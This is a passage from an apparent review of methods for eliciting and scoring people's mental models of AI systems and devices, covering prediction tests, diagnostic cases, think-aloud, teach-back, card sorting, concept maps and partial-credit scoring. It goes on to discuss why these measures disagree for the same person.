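|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 5.5% | 0.07% |
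| Uses the wrong rule | 76% | 56% | 40% |
| Uses the correct rule | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

On a test of five questions, someone who guesses reaches 80% almost one time in five. A thirty-question test almost completely rules out passing by guessing, but it is much less effective at ruling out passing with the wrong rule. On an even longer test, the person using the wrong rule would eventually score below 80%, but only because their expected score is below 80%. If their rule agreed with the algorithm on 90% of pairs, their expected score would be 86%, and a longer test would make them more likely to pass.

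### Asking about the cases where the models disagree

Diagnostic cases, on which a correct and an incorrect mental model give different answers, are a better way to tell the models apart. Suppose two posts each have 10,000 views. The first is 40 words long, with 500 likes and 10 retweets, so the real formula gives it (500 − 20 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.03. The second is 12 words long, with 300 likes and 20 retweets, which gives −0.01. The algorithm ranks the long post first, but a person who uses the word-count rule will choose the short one.

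With the right-wing rule, only about 6 of 30 ordinary test pairs would be diagnostic. A person with the wrong rule and a person with the right one do equally well on the other 24, so those answers cannot help tell them apart. On the diagnostic pairs, the person with the wrong rule is correct about 5% of the time and the person with the right rule about 95%. One correct answer to a diagnostic pair is therefore 19 times as likely from the person with the right rule, and two correct answers are 361 times as likely. Ten diagnostic pairs would separate these two people far better than a hundred pairs on which their rules agree.

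However, the researcher has to know which wrong rule to test for. A pair that exposes the word-count rule may not expose the right-wing rule. A score near 50% on diagnostic pairs might also come from someone who is guessing or using a third rule that the researcher hasn't thought of. In the likes condition, no pairs in the test material could separate likes from retweets, so the researchers would have needed to find or invent posts with many likes and few retweets.

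Popowski and colleagues used this approach in an earlier version of their study. One algorithm there divided likes by views, and people predicted it better than the theory allowed. Many of the rules people described had nothing to do with that ratio. The researchers simulated the scores those rules would have earned and found that they could account for the extra accuracy. They then ran a second study with posts chosen to break the correlations between the ratio and those rules, and accuracy fell. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the table of agreements, because the researchers changed the correlations and measured the effect on accuracy.

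The score of the person using the right-wing rule could fall even if both people's mental models stayed the same. By the calculation above, that person would score 50% if the rule agreed with the algorithm on only half of the pairs. If the correlation reversed, so that the rule agreed on 21% of pairs, they would score 24%, which is much worse than guessing. The person with the correct rule would still score 95%.

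The person's score could fall even if the correlation stayed the same. Because the test used only posts from the top and bottom eighths of the ranking, a fairly weak correlation could produce high agreement. If the two features follow bell curves, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for a wrong rule to agree with the algorithm on 79% of these extreme pairs. On pairs picked at random from the same posts, the rule would agree on only about 61%, and the person's expected score would drop from 76% to about 60%. Popowski and colleagues had a good reason to use extreme pairs, since people need contrast to notice a pattern at all, but this choice inflates the scores of rules that are only loosely related to the real one.

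### A wrong theory of the thermostat

People can use a wrong model for years if it gives them the answers they need. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two theories that Americans had about their home thermostats. In the feedback theory, which is roughly correct, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster.

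Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but the evidence was thin. Of 12 people interviewed in detail in Michigan, two gave the full theory and at least three gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house to the usual temperature sooner. The third source was an unpublished survey of 43 students.

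The valve theory gives good answers to everyday questions. It correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, though the actual reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls and roof. It also implies that you should turn the heat up in cold weather, which is sensible in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold.

Kempton even defends the practice of turning the thermostat up high when entering a cold house. The air gets no warmer in the first few minutes than it would at a normal setting. But when the air reaches the right temperature, the walls, the furniture and the person's clothes are still cold, so extra warmth for a while makes the person comfortable sooner.

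The more accurate theory could lead people to wrong conclusions. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to burn even more fuel in the morning to reheat the house and everything in it. He was right about how a thermostat works but had no theory of how houses lose heat. The valve theory leads directly to the correct answer, since under that theory a lower setting means less fuel.

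The theory's main drawback is that it leads people to keep adjusting the dial, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. A householder could find the error by timing how long a thermometer takes to reach 20 degrees with the dial at 20 and then at 30, but few people have a reason to.

People's use of the dial may not reveal which theory they hold either. A man whom Kempton calls Bill explained the valve theory in detail but felt that turning the heat up high was sinful, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and waited, as someone with the feedback theory would. This is a problem for Kempton's own evidence about behaviour, which came from automatic recordings in New Jersey houses. Kempton had not interviewed the occupants, so inferring their theories from their adjustments is a guess. The two categories may also be too simple. *Case studies of mental models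 in home heat control*, a later British study, could identify the feedback theory in people's accounts but found the other theories ambiguous.

### When it helps to know how a device works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, compared people who knew how a device worked with people who had only learned which buttons to press. They taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches and buttons. Half of them first learned a story in which the panel controlled the weapons of the starship *Enterprise*, and had to pass a quiz on it before continuing. In the story, power ran from the ship through a booster to two storage units, called accumulators, and either one could fire the weapons. The other half learned the steps by rote. Both groups learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

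People who knew the story learned each procedure 28% faster on average than the rote group. This saved them about 760 seconds in total, less than the 1,141 seconds it took to learn the story. A week later, they carried out the two normal procedures correctly 99% and 97% of the time, compared with 95% and 87% for the rote group. The difference was larger for some malfunctions, which a study of normal operation alone would have missed. When the second accumulator failed, everyone who knew the story handled it correctly, compared with 63% of the rote group. People who knew the story also took 48% of the available shortcuts, while the rote group took 16%.

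Many people in both groups seem to have reduced their training to a simple rule: if the panel doesn't work with one accumulator, try the other before giving up. That rule leads to the correct procedure for several of the malfunctions. But in one malfunction, a light showed that the first accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the weapons and there was no point in trying the second. A week after training, only 11% of the people who knew the story and 21% of the rote group got this right. With fewer than 20 people in each group, that difference means little. But the people who knew the story had passed a quiz on what the light meant, and most of them still used the simple rule, so a person who has a correct model doesn't always use it.

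In a second experiment, ten people worked out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five who didn't know the story tried an average of 23 actions per problem, and the five who did tried 9. By their last run both groups needed about 8, although the group without the story had an extra run. Those who knew the story still explained faults by the flow of power, while the others had made up rules, such as one that the panel wouldn't work twice in a row. The sample was tiny, but a researcher who looked only at the final scores would have found no difference between the groups.

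Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, varied what 30 people learned about the same panel. Those who learned how the controls connected to the parts inside needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, compared with 21.0 for those who didn't. A long explanation of the imaginary physics of the weapons made no reliable difference. So a person could score well on a quiz about a system's principles without that knowledge helping them operate it.

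Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowledge of a device's workings helps when people need to work out what to do and can use that knowledge to do it. It is most likely to help with a new device, a fault, an unfamiliar goal, a search for a quicker method or a procedure they have partly forgotten. It doesn't help with making a phone call, because the steps are few and obvious. It can also do harm if people misremember it.

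### Whether prediction is enough

Given this evidence, one could reasonably argue that most users need only functional understanding. Kieras (1985) found in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions* that people largely agreed on how to operate everyday electronic devices but gave sketchy and inconsistent accounts of how the devices worked inside. Kempton argues that a good theory for designing thermostats may not be a good one for using them. Popowski and colleagues take a similar view of feeds.

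The reply is sound as long as the user keeps meeting the same kind of cases. The valve theory meets this condition because higher settings will use more fuel for as long as houses lose heat. The word-count rule depends on a particular collection of posts, and its user cannot tell when that collection has changed. A high prediction score does not distinguish between these two situations.

Popowski and colleagues say that their theory would need extending to cover spotting a system's errors. Their rating scale shows why. A person could get a complete match by saying that the feed favoured well-written posts, without knowing anything about how the language model judged the writing. Suppose that such a model agrees with human readers on 90% of pairs. A user who predicts its choices by judging the writing for themselves will be right 90% of the time, but will fail to predict any of the model's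 mistakes, which make up the other 10%.

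## What each elicitation method records and what it misses

Someone who predicts a language model's choices by judging the writing for themselves may be right nine times in ten, but a researcher can't tell from the score how they did it. To find out, the researcher has to get them to express their mental model. Sanchez and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into four families. Researchers can lead a conversation, as in an interview; let the participant do most of the talking, by thinking aloud or teaching; ask for structured judgments, such as predictions; or have the participant make or arrange something, such as a drawing or a set of cards.

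### Talking during and after the task

In a think-aloud task, people say what they are thinking while they use the system. In the original method, as Block and Ragan describe it in *Micro-entries*, the researcher demonstrated thinking aloud on an example, then let the participant work without interruption, apart from a reminder to keep talking after a long silence. The researcher then transcribed the comments with timestamps and sorted them into categories. Hoffman and colleagues say the method can provide rich information about mental models but takes a lot of analysis.

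What people talk about depends on the task. During routine use, they mostly have reason to mention what they want and what the system just did, which is evidence of functional understanding. When something goes wrong, they have reason to talk about the parts. In Kieras and Bovair's second experiment, the people who knew how the *Enterprise* panel worked explained its faults in terms of the flow of power.

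Block and Ragan cite evidence that people stop talking when a task demands a lot of thought, so the transcript tends to have the least detail where researchers most want it. Prompting people to talk can interrupt their thinking or improve it, as talking seems to have done for people in the sugar factory task who had also received an explanation. Some researchers ask questions during the task, which brings out specific beliefs but makes the results depend heavily on their skill at asking.

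Retrospection avoids interrupting the task because participants describe their reasoning afterward, often while watching a recording of what they did. Hoffman and colleagues suggest prompts such as asking people to describe the system's major components or steps, or to imagine situations in which it might make bad decisions. The first prompt is meant to elicit structural understanding. The second could elicit either kind of understanding, since a person may know from experience that a system fails in certain cases without knowing why. A structured interview is similar, but the researcher sets the questions in advance, which makes the answers easier to compare or mark against a rubric.

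Both methods depend on memory. Block and Ragan note that people soon forget or misremember how they were thinking, and sometimes make things up. A recording reminds them what they did, but they still have to reconstruct why. A remark like "at first I thought" suggests that someone's mental model changed, but it isn't reliable evidence of what it was before. Interviews also miss knowledge that people can't put into words, like that of the sugar factory managers who left the question about their method blank.

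In teach-back, the participant explains the system to another person, who may be imaginary, and the researcher judges how accurate the explanation is. This suits structural understanding because it is hard to teach how something works without saying what affects what. Someone who has only used the system can still list instructions, which would be evidence of functional understanding. The method favours people who are good at explaining things. It can also overrate someone who has just read the AI's explanation and repeats it without understanding it.

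### Cards and diagrams

Card sorting needs less talking. The researcher writes one concept on each card, and the participant groups the cards that seem to belong together. The researcher uses the groups to infer how closely the participant relates each pair of concepts, and can compare the pattern with an expert's.

Hoffman and colleagues say that card sorting can give sparse data about events and processes because it produces only similarity ratings. For example, an expert and a novice might sort cards naming the parts of a car's cruise control, which uses a magnet on the drive shaft to measure speed. Both might put the magnet next to the drive shaft. Their identical cards would not show that the expert knows the magnet lets the control unit detect the shaft's rotation, while the novice might think it makes the shaft turn.

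In a diagram task, the participant draws and labels the links between concepts, and the researcher can then turn each link into a short statement and check it. This makes diagrams a good way to examine structural understanding. They are less informative about what the person expects the system to do, since a correct drawing may leave out how strong each effect is or which one prevails when two conflict. Diagrams also take time, and Block and Ragan say that people need instruction and practice to draw concept maps well.

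If people choose their own words, the researcher has to decide whether "speed" and "how fast it's going" are the same concept, and many such decisions can affect the results. A fixed set of concepts removes the need for these decisions. M-Tool presents its concepts as pictures, so people can take part without reading or writing. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which fishers at Lake Victoria in Tanzania used it to explain changes in the stock of Nile perch. After watching a video, practising and hearing a description of each picture, the fishers moved the pictures they thought relevant to the middle of the screen and joined them with arrows, using wider arrows for stronger influences.

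The same 30 people produced more complex models with M-Tool than in interviews, but they didn't necessarily reveal more knowledge. The researchers had expected the M-Tool models to be more complex because a diagram puts less strain on working memory. If that explains the difference, the interviews left things out. But M-Tool's pictures also show people concepts they might not have thought of on their own.

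In a second study, with 185 people, those with more education tended to draw more complex models. Van den Broek and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool works, since earlier research had linked education to complex thinking. It could also mean that schooling makes people better at drawing diagrams. If so, a study that compared users of an AI system by the complexity of their diagrams would partly be comparing their education.

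### Scoring an account against an expert's

Interviews, teach-back and diagrams all produce material that a researcher can break into propositions, short statements that link one concept to another. In their expert's explanation of cruise control, Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts and seven relations as well as the six propositions, and give a few examples of each. Here is one way of dividing the explanation that produces those totals:

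| | Expert's proposition | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A magnet is mounted on the drive shaft | mounted on |
| 2 | The control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation | detects |
| 3 | The control unit calculates the car's speed | calculates |
| 4 | The control unit controls an electric motor | controls |
| 5 | The electric motor is connected to the accelerator linkage | connected to |
| 6 | The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it is disengaged | adjusts, disengages |

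The ten concepts are the magnet, drive shaft, drive shaft rotation, control unit, car, car speed, electric motor, accelerator linkage, cruise control and engine speed. Completeness is the percentage of the expert's items that the user also mentions.

Suppose a user writes: "There's a magnet on the drive shaft. The control unit senses the shaft turning and works out the car's speed. The cruise control then changes the engine speed until you switch it off." This explanation contains propositions 1, 2, 3 and 6, so its completeness is 4/6, or 67%. It also contains eight of the ten concepts (80%) and five of the seven relations (71%). The list of missing items is more informative than any of these percentages. The items all concern the motor and the accelerator linkage, so the user has left out how the control unit affects the engine.

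Suppose a second user gives all six propositions and adds, "When the car goes too fast, the magnet grips the drive shaft and slows it down." This answer scores 100% on concepts, relations and propositions, because the formula counts only how many of the expert's items appear. But the added causal link is false. In the expert's account, the magnet only helps to measure speed, and the device acts only on the engine. The second user would expect the magnet to hold the car back on a steep downhill road, but the car may speed up.

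A researcher can catch the error by also calculating what share of the user's own propositions are correct. The first user, who scored lower on completeness, now scores higher, with 4/4 (100%) against the second user's 6/7 (86%). But neither measure reflects how much a mistake matters. If the second user had been wrong about the magnet's colour instead of its function, their score would have been the same.

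Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, distinguish three kinds of error in a mental model: a missing relevant element, an irrelevant element, and an incorrect relation between elements. Completeness falls when something is missing or a wrong relation replaces the right one, but not when the user adds something irrelevant or false to a complete answer.

The form of the answer also limits which errors a researcher can find. If people only list elements, the researcher can find missing and irrelevant ones. If people also link the elements, the researcher can find some wrong relations too, but the links need a direction for the researcher to be able to find all three kinds of error.

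To collect such links, Schrills and Franke propose that people watch a mock medical AI classify patients, then choose from lists to reconstruct its rules. A person might say that if a patient's blood glucose is above a certain level, fatigue makes a diagnosis of diabetes more likely. The researchers would have written the rules themselves, so they could check every part of the answer. In a study of a real neural network, there may be no list of rules to compare answers with, and an expert's account of the network may be incomplete or wrong, in which case a user's correct answer could be marked wrong. Schrills and Franke had not yet tried the method when they proposed it.

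### Partial credit for predictions

Prediction tasks mainly measure functional understanding, and a person using a wrong rule can still do well at them. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction. The rating helps distinguish a lucky guess from a firm belief. The reason may show which rule the person used, but someone has to read and classify the responses. Hoffman and colleagues also say that researchers need a clear rationale for the cases they choose.

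Researchers usually mark each prediction right or wrong, which loses information when the AI has many options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people watch an AI agent play noughts and crosses on a 36-square board, where four in a row won. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of three explanations, with one group seeing none. Participants predicted the agent's next move four times.

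Marking answers as right or wrong showed no significant differences between the groups. Only 10 of the 86 people got the first move right, and only three got each of the next two. With about 11 people in each group, most groups had no correct answers on either of those two moves, so they could hardly differ. They could hardly differ on the last move, which won the game, because about nine in ten people got it right.

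But the wrong answers were not all equally wrong. The agent estimated how good each free square was before it moved, so the researchers could see where each person's prediction came in its ranking. On the second move, the agent chose D2. Here is how some possible predictions would score:

| Predicted square | Agent's ranking | Right or wrong | Loss in rank | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 1st | Right | 0 | Best |
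| E3 | 2nd | Wrong | 1 | A |
| G3 | 4th | Wrong | 3 | A |
| A3 | 28th | Wrong | 27 | F |

Loss in rank is the number of places between the agent's choice and the person's. The grades are a coarser version of this, with an A for the agent's top four squares, a B for the next four, and so on down to an F for anything below sixteenth.

Loss in value is the agent's estimate for the move it made minus its estimate for the move the person predicted. It shows whether a wrong prediction was close. In another game that Koujalgi and colleagues analysed, the agent expected its four options to earn 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. A person who predicted the second option would have a loss of 59 points, and one who predicted the third would have a loss of 315, although the two options are only one place apart in rank.

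Their last measure scores a group. It ranks the squares by how many people chose each one, then measures how far this ranking overlaps with the agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had to adjust an existing formula because the original gave 0.57 to a group in which everyone had made the correct prediction. A single number for each group is easy to present, but it doesn't show how much the people in the group varied, which most statistical tests need.

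The finer measures showed one significant difference, while right-or-wrong marking had shown none. On the first move, people who saw a particular pair of explanations were 15.4 places off on average, while the averages for the other groups ranged from 5.1 to 10.6. This difference may be due to chance. If the four moves were independent and the groups did not really differ, at least one of the four tests would still reach this level of significance about one time in five. The pair itself also seems unlikely to have caused the larger error, because people who saw all three explanations, including that pair, were only 6.8 places off.

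Partial credit can also make a question too easy. On the second move, 62% of people chose G3, which earned an A. Nearly everyone had failed this question under right-or-wrong marking, but nearly everyone passed it with partial credit, and it was no better at separating the groups. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study, in which 124 people made 14 predictions with only four options each, and found no significant difference between its groups on any measure. They say it is unclear whether their methods are good enough.

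Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had more success with loss in value in *"Loss in Value": What it revealed about WHO an explanation serves well and WHEN* (2025). Their 69 participants predicted 17 moves in a similar game, with either the original explanations or a redesigned version. The two groups appeared to differ on one move when predictions were marked right or wrong, and on six when they were scored by loss in value. The researchers identified these six differences by looking at graphs, which is weaker evidence than a statistical test. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the paper that introduced the measure.

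The follow-up analysis of those six moves is more convincing. The redesigned version listed the agent's five best options for its previous move. For three of the six moves, the game was still going the same way, so picking from the old list usually gave a good prediction. For the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date, but people who had seen it still picked from it significantly more often than people who had not. The written comments helped the researchers work this out. An average over all 17 moves would have mixed the cases where the list helped with those where it misled people.

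A small loss does not always mean that a person has a good mental model of the AI. Someone who ignores the AI and picks the move they would make themselves will score well if both they and the AI play well. The measures also require an AI that gives a value to each of its options. Many systems do this, but those values describe how the AI ranks its options, and a person can pick the second-ranked option for a reason unrelated to how the AI works.

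### Judging an explanation someone else wrote

Asking people what they think of a given explanation is quicker. In the simplest version, the nearest neighbour task, people choose which of several explanations or diagrams comes closest to what they believe. The answers are easy to count, and with well-chosen options they can reveal structural understanding. Block and Ragan describe a study in which physics students were given a problem and asked which other problem they would solve in the same way. From their choices, the researchers could tell who had noticed the underlying physics and who had relied on superficial resemblance.

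The weakness of asking people to choose from a list of explanations is that they only have to recognise an answer. They may pick one that contains details they had never thought about, or choose the most sophisticated one because they overestimate their understanding. If none of the options fits, their choice may be poor evidence of what they believe.

In the glitch detector task, people look for mistakes that the researcher has planted in an explanation. For the cruise control, the researcher might write that the control unit calculates speed from the position of the accelerator. A person who objects that the unit uses the drive shaft has shown some structural understanding. The score should also account for correct statements that the person marks as wrong, since someone who objected to every sentence would find all the planted mistakes.

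As with diagnostic cases, the researcher has to think of the misconception first. Another problem is what Hoffman and colleagues call knowledge shields, which are arguments people use to protect an oversimplified understanding. Someone who believes that cruise control only monitors the accelerator might read about the drive shaft and dismiss it as a minor technical detail.

In ShadowBox, people compare their understanding with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues recommend a short version for XAI. The participant reads a question, such as how a car's cruise control works, and a proposed answer, then lists what is good and bad about the answer. Then they see an expert's list and compare it with their own. The researcher gets two short lists to compare, which is much less work than analysing an interview. The lists can show structural understanding, but only of the points the participant chose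 to comment on.

An example from Hoffman and colleagues shows how ambiguous such a list can be. A sample comment on the cruise control explanation reads, "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed." But the explanation doesn't say that it does. It says that the control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed. The comment could come from someone who misread the text, or who understands the difference and wants the text to be clearer. A follow-up question would settle this but make the method slower.

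### Asking people changes what they know

These methods can change a participant's mental model as well as record it. Hoffman and colleagues review research showing that people understand something better after explaining it to themselves, whether or not anyone asked them to, and that explaining an expert's answers also helps. Participants therefore learn from teach-back and retrospection. They also learn from ShadowBox, because they finish by reading an expert's opinion. Prediction tasks teach people about the AI if they see the right answer after each prediction, as they did in both game studies.

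If a study asks some participants to explain the AI before everyone takes a performance test, and those participants do better, the explaining may have caused it, and they no longer represent the participants who were not asked. Asking after the test avoids this, but their explanations then include whatever they learned during the test.

Hoffman and colleagues' ideal task would show both the researcher and the user what is good and bad about the user's mental model. This makes sense for training, or for a company that wants its users to understand its product. In an experiment, measuring users' understanding conflicts with improving it, because the better the task corrects people, the less their later answers resemble those of ordinary users.

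Block and Ragan's method, micro-entries, has this conflict too. While people use a system, they repeatedly write down patterns they have noticed and how they explain them. The researcher gets a dated series of beliefs and can see what someone was doing when a belief changed, which an interview at the end would not show. Block and Ragan based the method partly on microgenetic studies, in which researchers test people often enough to observe learning as it happens. They note that such studies assume the testing doesn't affect behaviour. But they also recommend micro-entries because writing them encourages people to reflect and reach a better understanding. If the entries have that effect, the assumption is false. The method would still show how ideas develop in people who stop to think about a system, but most users probably don't do that.

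People also tend to overrate their understanding until they try to explain it, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Block and Ragan quote a description of how a theory that seems complete in someone's head "suddenly develops gaping holes and inconsistencies" when they write it down. Asking people to express their understanding can correct the overestimate, according to Hoffman and colleagues, who cite Rozenblit and Keil (2002) among others.

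People's ratings of their own understanding may depend on when the researcher asks. Someone who has just read an AI's explanation will probably give a higher rating than someone who has just struggled to describe the AI, even if they know the same amount. Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale for explanations includes the statement "I understand this explanation", and they define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand. That feeling is worth measuring because it may affect how much people rely on the AI, but a rating can't replace an account of what they believe about it. A study that collects ratings before and after people explain the system can estimate how much they overrated their understanding at first.

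### How researchers choose

Sanchez's review of mental model studies found that, despite these trade-offs, researchers choose a method largely based on the type of system and the habits of their research community. This is especially true of work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance systems.

This makes it harder to compare fields. If researchers mostly use prediction tests to study one kind of system and interviews to study another, people may appear to have functional knowledge of the first and structural knowledge of the second simply because of how the researchers asked. In their later workshop paper, Sanchez and colleagues similarly say that results are difficult to compare because each method rests on different assumptions about what counts as a mental model.

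The review also found that some studies elicit mental models to evaluate what people understand about one particular system, while others do so to discover people's everyday theories about a whole class of systems. Evaluating understanding requires a correct answer to compare people's accounts with. When the aim is to discover everyday theories, scoring people against an expert's list could hide the ideas the researcher hopes to find.

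Some of those ideas are neither functional nor structural. Sanchez found that studies also deal with analogies and with accounts that treat the AI as if it were a person. A driver might say that cruise control is like having someone else's foot on the pedal. This analogy contains none of the expert's six propositions, so its completeness is zero. Yet it correctly implies that the car will use more throttle going uphill, and it doesn't suggest that a magnet will slow the car going downhill.

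The review offers nine guidelines to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately. The example of the foot on the pedal suggests that researchers who combine methods should let people describe the system in their own words before showing them a list of concepts or an expert's explanation. After people have seen the magnet and the drive shaft, researchers can no longer find out whether they would have mentioned those parts unprompted.

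## Why diagrams, predictions and other measures disagree for the same person

The driver who compares cruise control to someone else's foot on the pedal would score poorly on an expert's checklist but might do well on a prediction task. Researchers who test the same people with several methods often find this kind of disagreement.

### What the cited studies found

Hoffman and colleagues warn that people who draw better diagrams may not make better predictions, citing a 2002 conference paper by St-Cyr and Burns that reports an experiment on mental models and interface design. They describe the result in one sentence and give no sample size, scores or correlation. They also list the paper as an example of card sorting, not of diagramming or prediction, so it is unclear from their account what the participants did. This evidence indicates that the two measures can disagree, but not how often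 or by how much.

*How Influential Are Mental Models on Interaction Performance?* (Xie, Zhou and Wang, 2017), a later study of websites, shows in more detail how a better diagram can even go with worse performance. In the study, 32 students looked up facts about Chinese history on three 13-page websites, with pages linked in a chain, a tree or a dense net. The students also sorted cards labelled with the page titles and drew the paths between pages. The researchers scored the card sorts and drawings from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the real site.

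Students with more accurate diagrams took longer to find things and clicked more, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues had predicted. This was probably because the sites differed. The net had 33 links, while the tree had 12 and the chain had 8, so the net was harder to draw but gave students more short routes to a page. Within each site, neither the diagrams nor the card sorts had a significant effect on performance. Pooling results from several versions of an AI system could produce the same kind of misleading correlation.

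Xie and colleagues conclude that diagrams elicit mental models better than card sorting, because only the diagram scores were related to performance. That is a weak argument, because the relationship was in the wrong direction. The card-sorting scores were also unlikely to correlate with anything, since their average was roughly 0.9 or higher out of 1, judging by the paper's regression. In the paper's worked example, two diagrams contain the same 13 pages, so their card-sorting score is a perfect 1. But the diagrams share 24 links and differ on 42, so their diagram score is 24/(24 + 42), or 0.36.

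Hoffman and colleagues also write that there is enough evidence to conclude that different elicitation methods "can converge", meaning that methods intended to measure the same knowledge in the same people can agree. But one of the two sources they cite for this found very little convergence.

Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001), in *Mental Model Assessments*, gave 36 people the same twenty terms about driving. Each person rated how related each pair of terms was, drew a concept map of the terms, and sorted them as cards. The average correlation between one person's results on different methods was very low, and lower than the average correlation between different people's results on the same method. So a person's card sort tended to look more like another person's card sort than like their own concept map. The order of the tasks also affected the results, though only about six people did the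 tasks in each of the six possible orders.

Hoffman and colleagues claim only that methods can converge, and Fiore, Fowlkes and Martin-Milham (2000) would have supported that claim better. *Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models* asked experts about behaviours that show situation awareness, or knowing what is going on around you. It found substantial agreement between measures and less between groups of experts, the reverse of what Evans and colleagues found.

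Experts may have settled ideas that give similar results whatever the method, while other people work out an answer on the spot to suit the task. This is a guess, but if it is right, people who have used an unfamiliar AI system for an hour will probably be more like the drivers than the experts.

Two measures might disagree because they draw on different knowledge, because the method affects the answer, or because the scores contain error. Averaging the scores would help if the problem is error, but if the measures draw on different knowledge, both scores may be correct, and averaging them would hide what the person knows and doesn't know.

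### Methods that draw on different knowledge

In the ranking experiment, the algorithm that combined likes, retweets and views counted retweets against a post. Someone could correctly draw a diagram with arrows from all three to the ranking but still predict badly if they assumed that retweets help a post. The woman who went by word count would have drawn a wrong diagram but predicted well. Each person's diagram and prediction scores could disagree without any measurement error, because the first person has some structural understanding and the second has some functional understanding.

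An experiment with a combat flight simulator shows how much the type of judgment matters. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, 96 pairs of students practised flying together and then judged the same eight parts of the task in three ways. They put the parts in the order they would do them, rated how related each pair of parts was, and rated how strongly each part would increase or decrease each of the others. The researchers then scored how similar partners' answers were on each measure.

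Partners who were alike on one measure were mostly not alike on the others, which suggests that the three measures didn't all capture the same thing. The strongest relationship, between the relatedness ratings and the cause ratings, was equivalent to a correlation of 0.26, and the orderings had no significant relationship with either. When the researchers compared each student with everyone they had not flown with, which made 18,240 pairs, the strongest correlation fell to 0.16. Those pairs reuse the same 192 people, so they contain less information than 18,240 independent pairs would.

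Suppose a student puts "find the enemy" first, "avoid enemy fire" second and "destroy your target" third. This order doesn't directly link finding and destroying. The same student might rate finding and destroying as highly related, and say that finding the enemy greatly increases the chance of destroying the target but not the other way round. These answers are consistent, but a researcher who treated all three as measures of one mental model would find that they disagree.

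The researchers checked whether their similarity formulas had caused the low correlations. Scores from two different formulas applied to the same judgments agreed much better than scores from one formula applied to two kinds of judgment. So the disagreement came mainly from what they had asked people to judge.

Measures that draw on different knowledge can each be useful. Rowe and Cooke (1995), in *Measuring mental models*, compared four measures of mental models with people's performance. Three predicted performance, and two did so independently, so each captured something relevant that the other missed. Rowe and Cooke judged the measures against performance because researchers had not agreed on a measure of mental models. The review *Team mental models* (2000) still described the best method for teams as unclear.

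Rowe and Cooke wanted a measure to use in job training, so it was sensible to judge measures by how well they predicted performance. The same standard would be circular in a study that asks whether performance reflects understanding. A researcher who dropped every measure that failed to predict performance would keep only those that agree with it, and might conclude that performance is a good surrogate for understanding.

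The best measure also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of how similar teammates' mental models were, covering 1,511 teams. Similarity predicted how well teammates worked together only when researchers used methods that captured how people organise their knowledge, such as ratings of how related two concepts are. But it was associated with better team performance whichever kind of method they used, including simple rating scales.

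### Methods that shape the answer

Even when two methods draw on the same knowledge, their formats can limit how well the results agree. Suppose a person sorts 20 terms into four piles of five, then draws a map that joins all 20 with the fewest possible links, which is 19. If they are completely consistent and link terms from different piles only where they have to, 16 links fall within piles and the other 3 join terms that the sorting had separated.

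Twenty terms make 190 pairs. The sort groups 40 of these pairs, and the map links 19, including 16 that the sort also groups. If a researcher scores each pair 1 when the person connected the two terms and 0 otherwise, the correlation between the sort and the map is only 0.52. Two strangers who sorted the cards identically would have a correlation of 1. Evans and colleagues may have compared their methods in another way, so this example doesn't explain their result. But it shows that two strangers' answers can match more closely than one person's answers on two tasks, even when everyone is consistent.

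Even a single diagram can give conflicting results, depending on how the researcher scores it. In *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning*, Schmidt, Rix and colleagues (2024) asked 58 apprentice vehicle mechanics to draw concept maps of how a bike, a traffic system and a fuel temperature control system work. Only the third-year apprentices had covered the fuel system in class, so a good measure should have shown a difference between them and the second-years on that system.

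One score divided the number of correct statements about how the system functions by the number of statements in the researchers' own map. The third-years averaged 0.57 and the second-years 0.36. The other score measured structure by dividing the number of links found in both the apprentice's map and the researchers' map by the number found in either. On this score the third-years averaged 0.14 and the second-years 0.16. A researcher using only the structure score would have concluded that the classes made no difference.

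The researchers' map of the bike shows how the scores can disagree. It links the wheel's rotation to the transmission of motion, and the transmission to the chain. An apprentice who linked the wheel's rotation directly to the chain got credit for a correct statement. But the structure score for this part of the map is 0/3, because the two maps contain three different links in total and none appears in both. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that their reference map may need to change to suit the field and the task.

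The comparison between the groups isn't perfect because the researchers revised their map of the fuel system between the two groups, from 31 statements to 27, which raised the third-years' content score a little. If we divide by 31 for both groups, the third-years' average falls to 0.50, still well above the second-years'. When each arrow also had to point the right way, the third-years' average fell to 0.48 and the second-years' to 0.32, but the gap remained.

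### How error lowers a correlation

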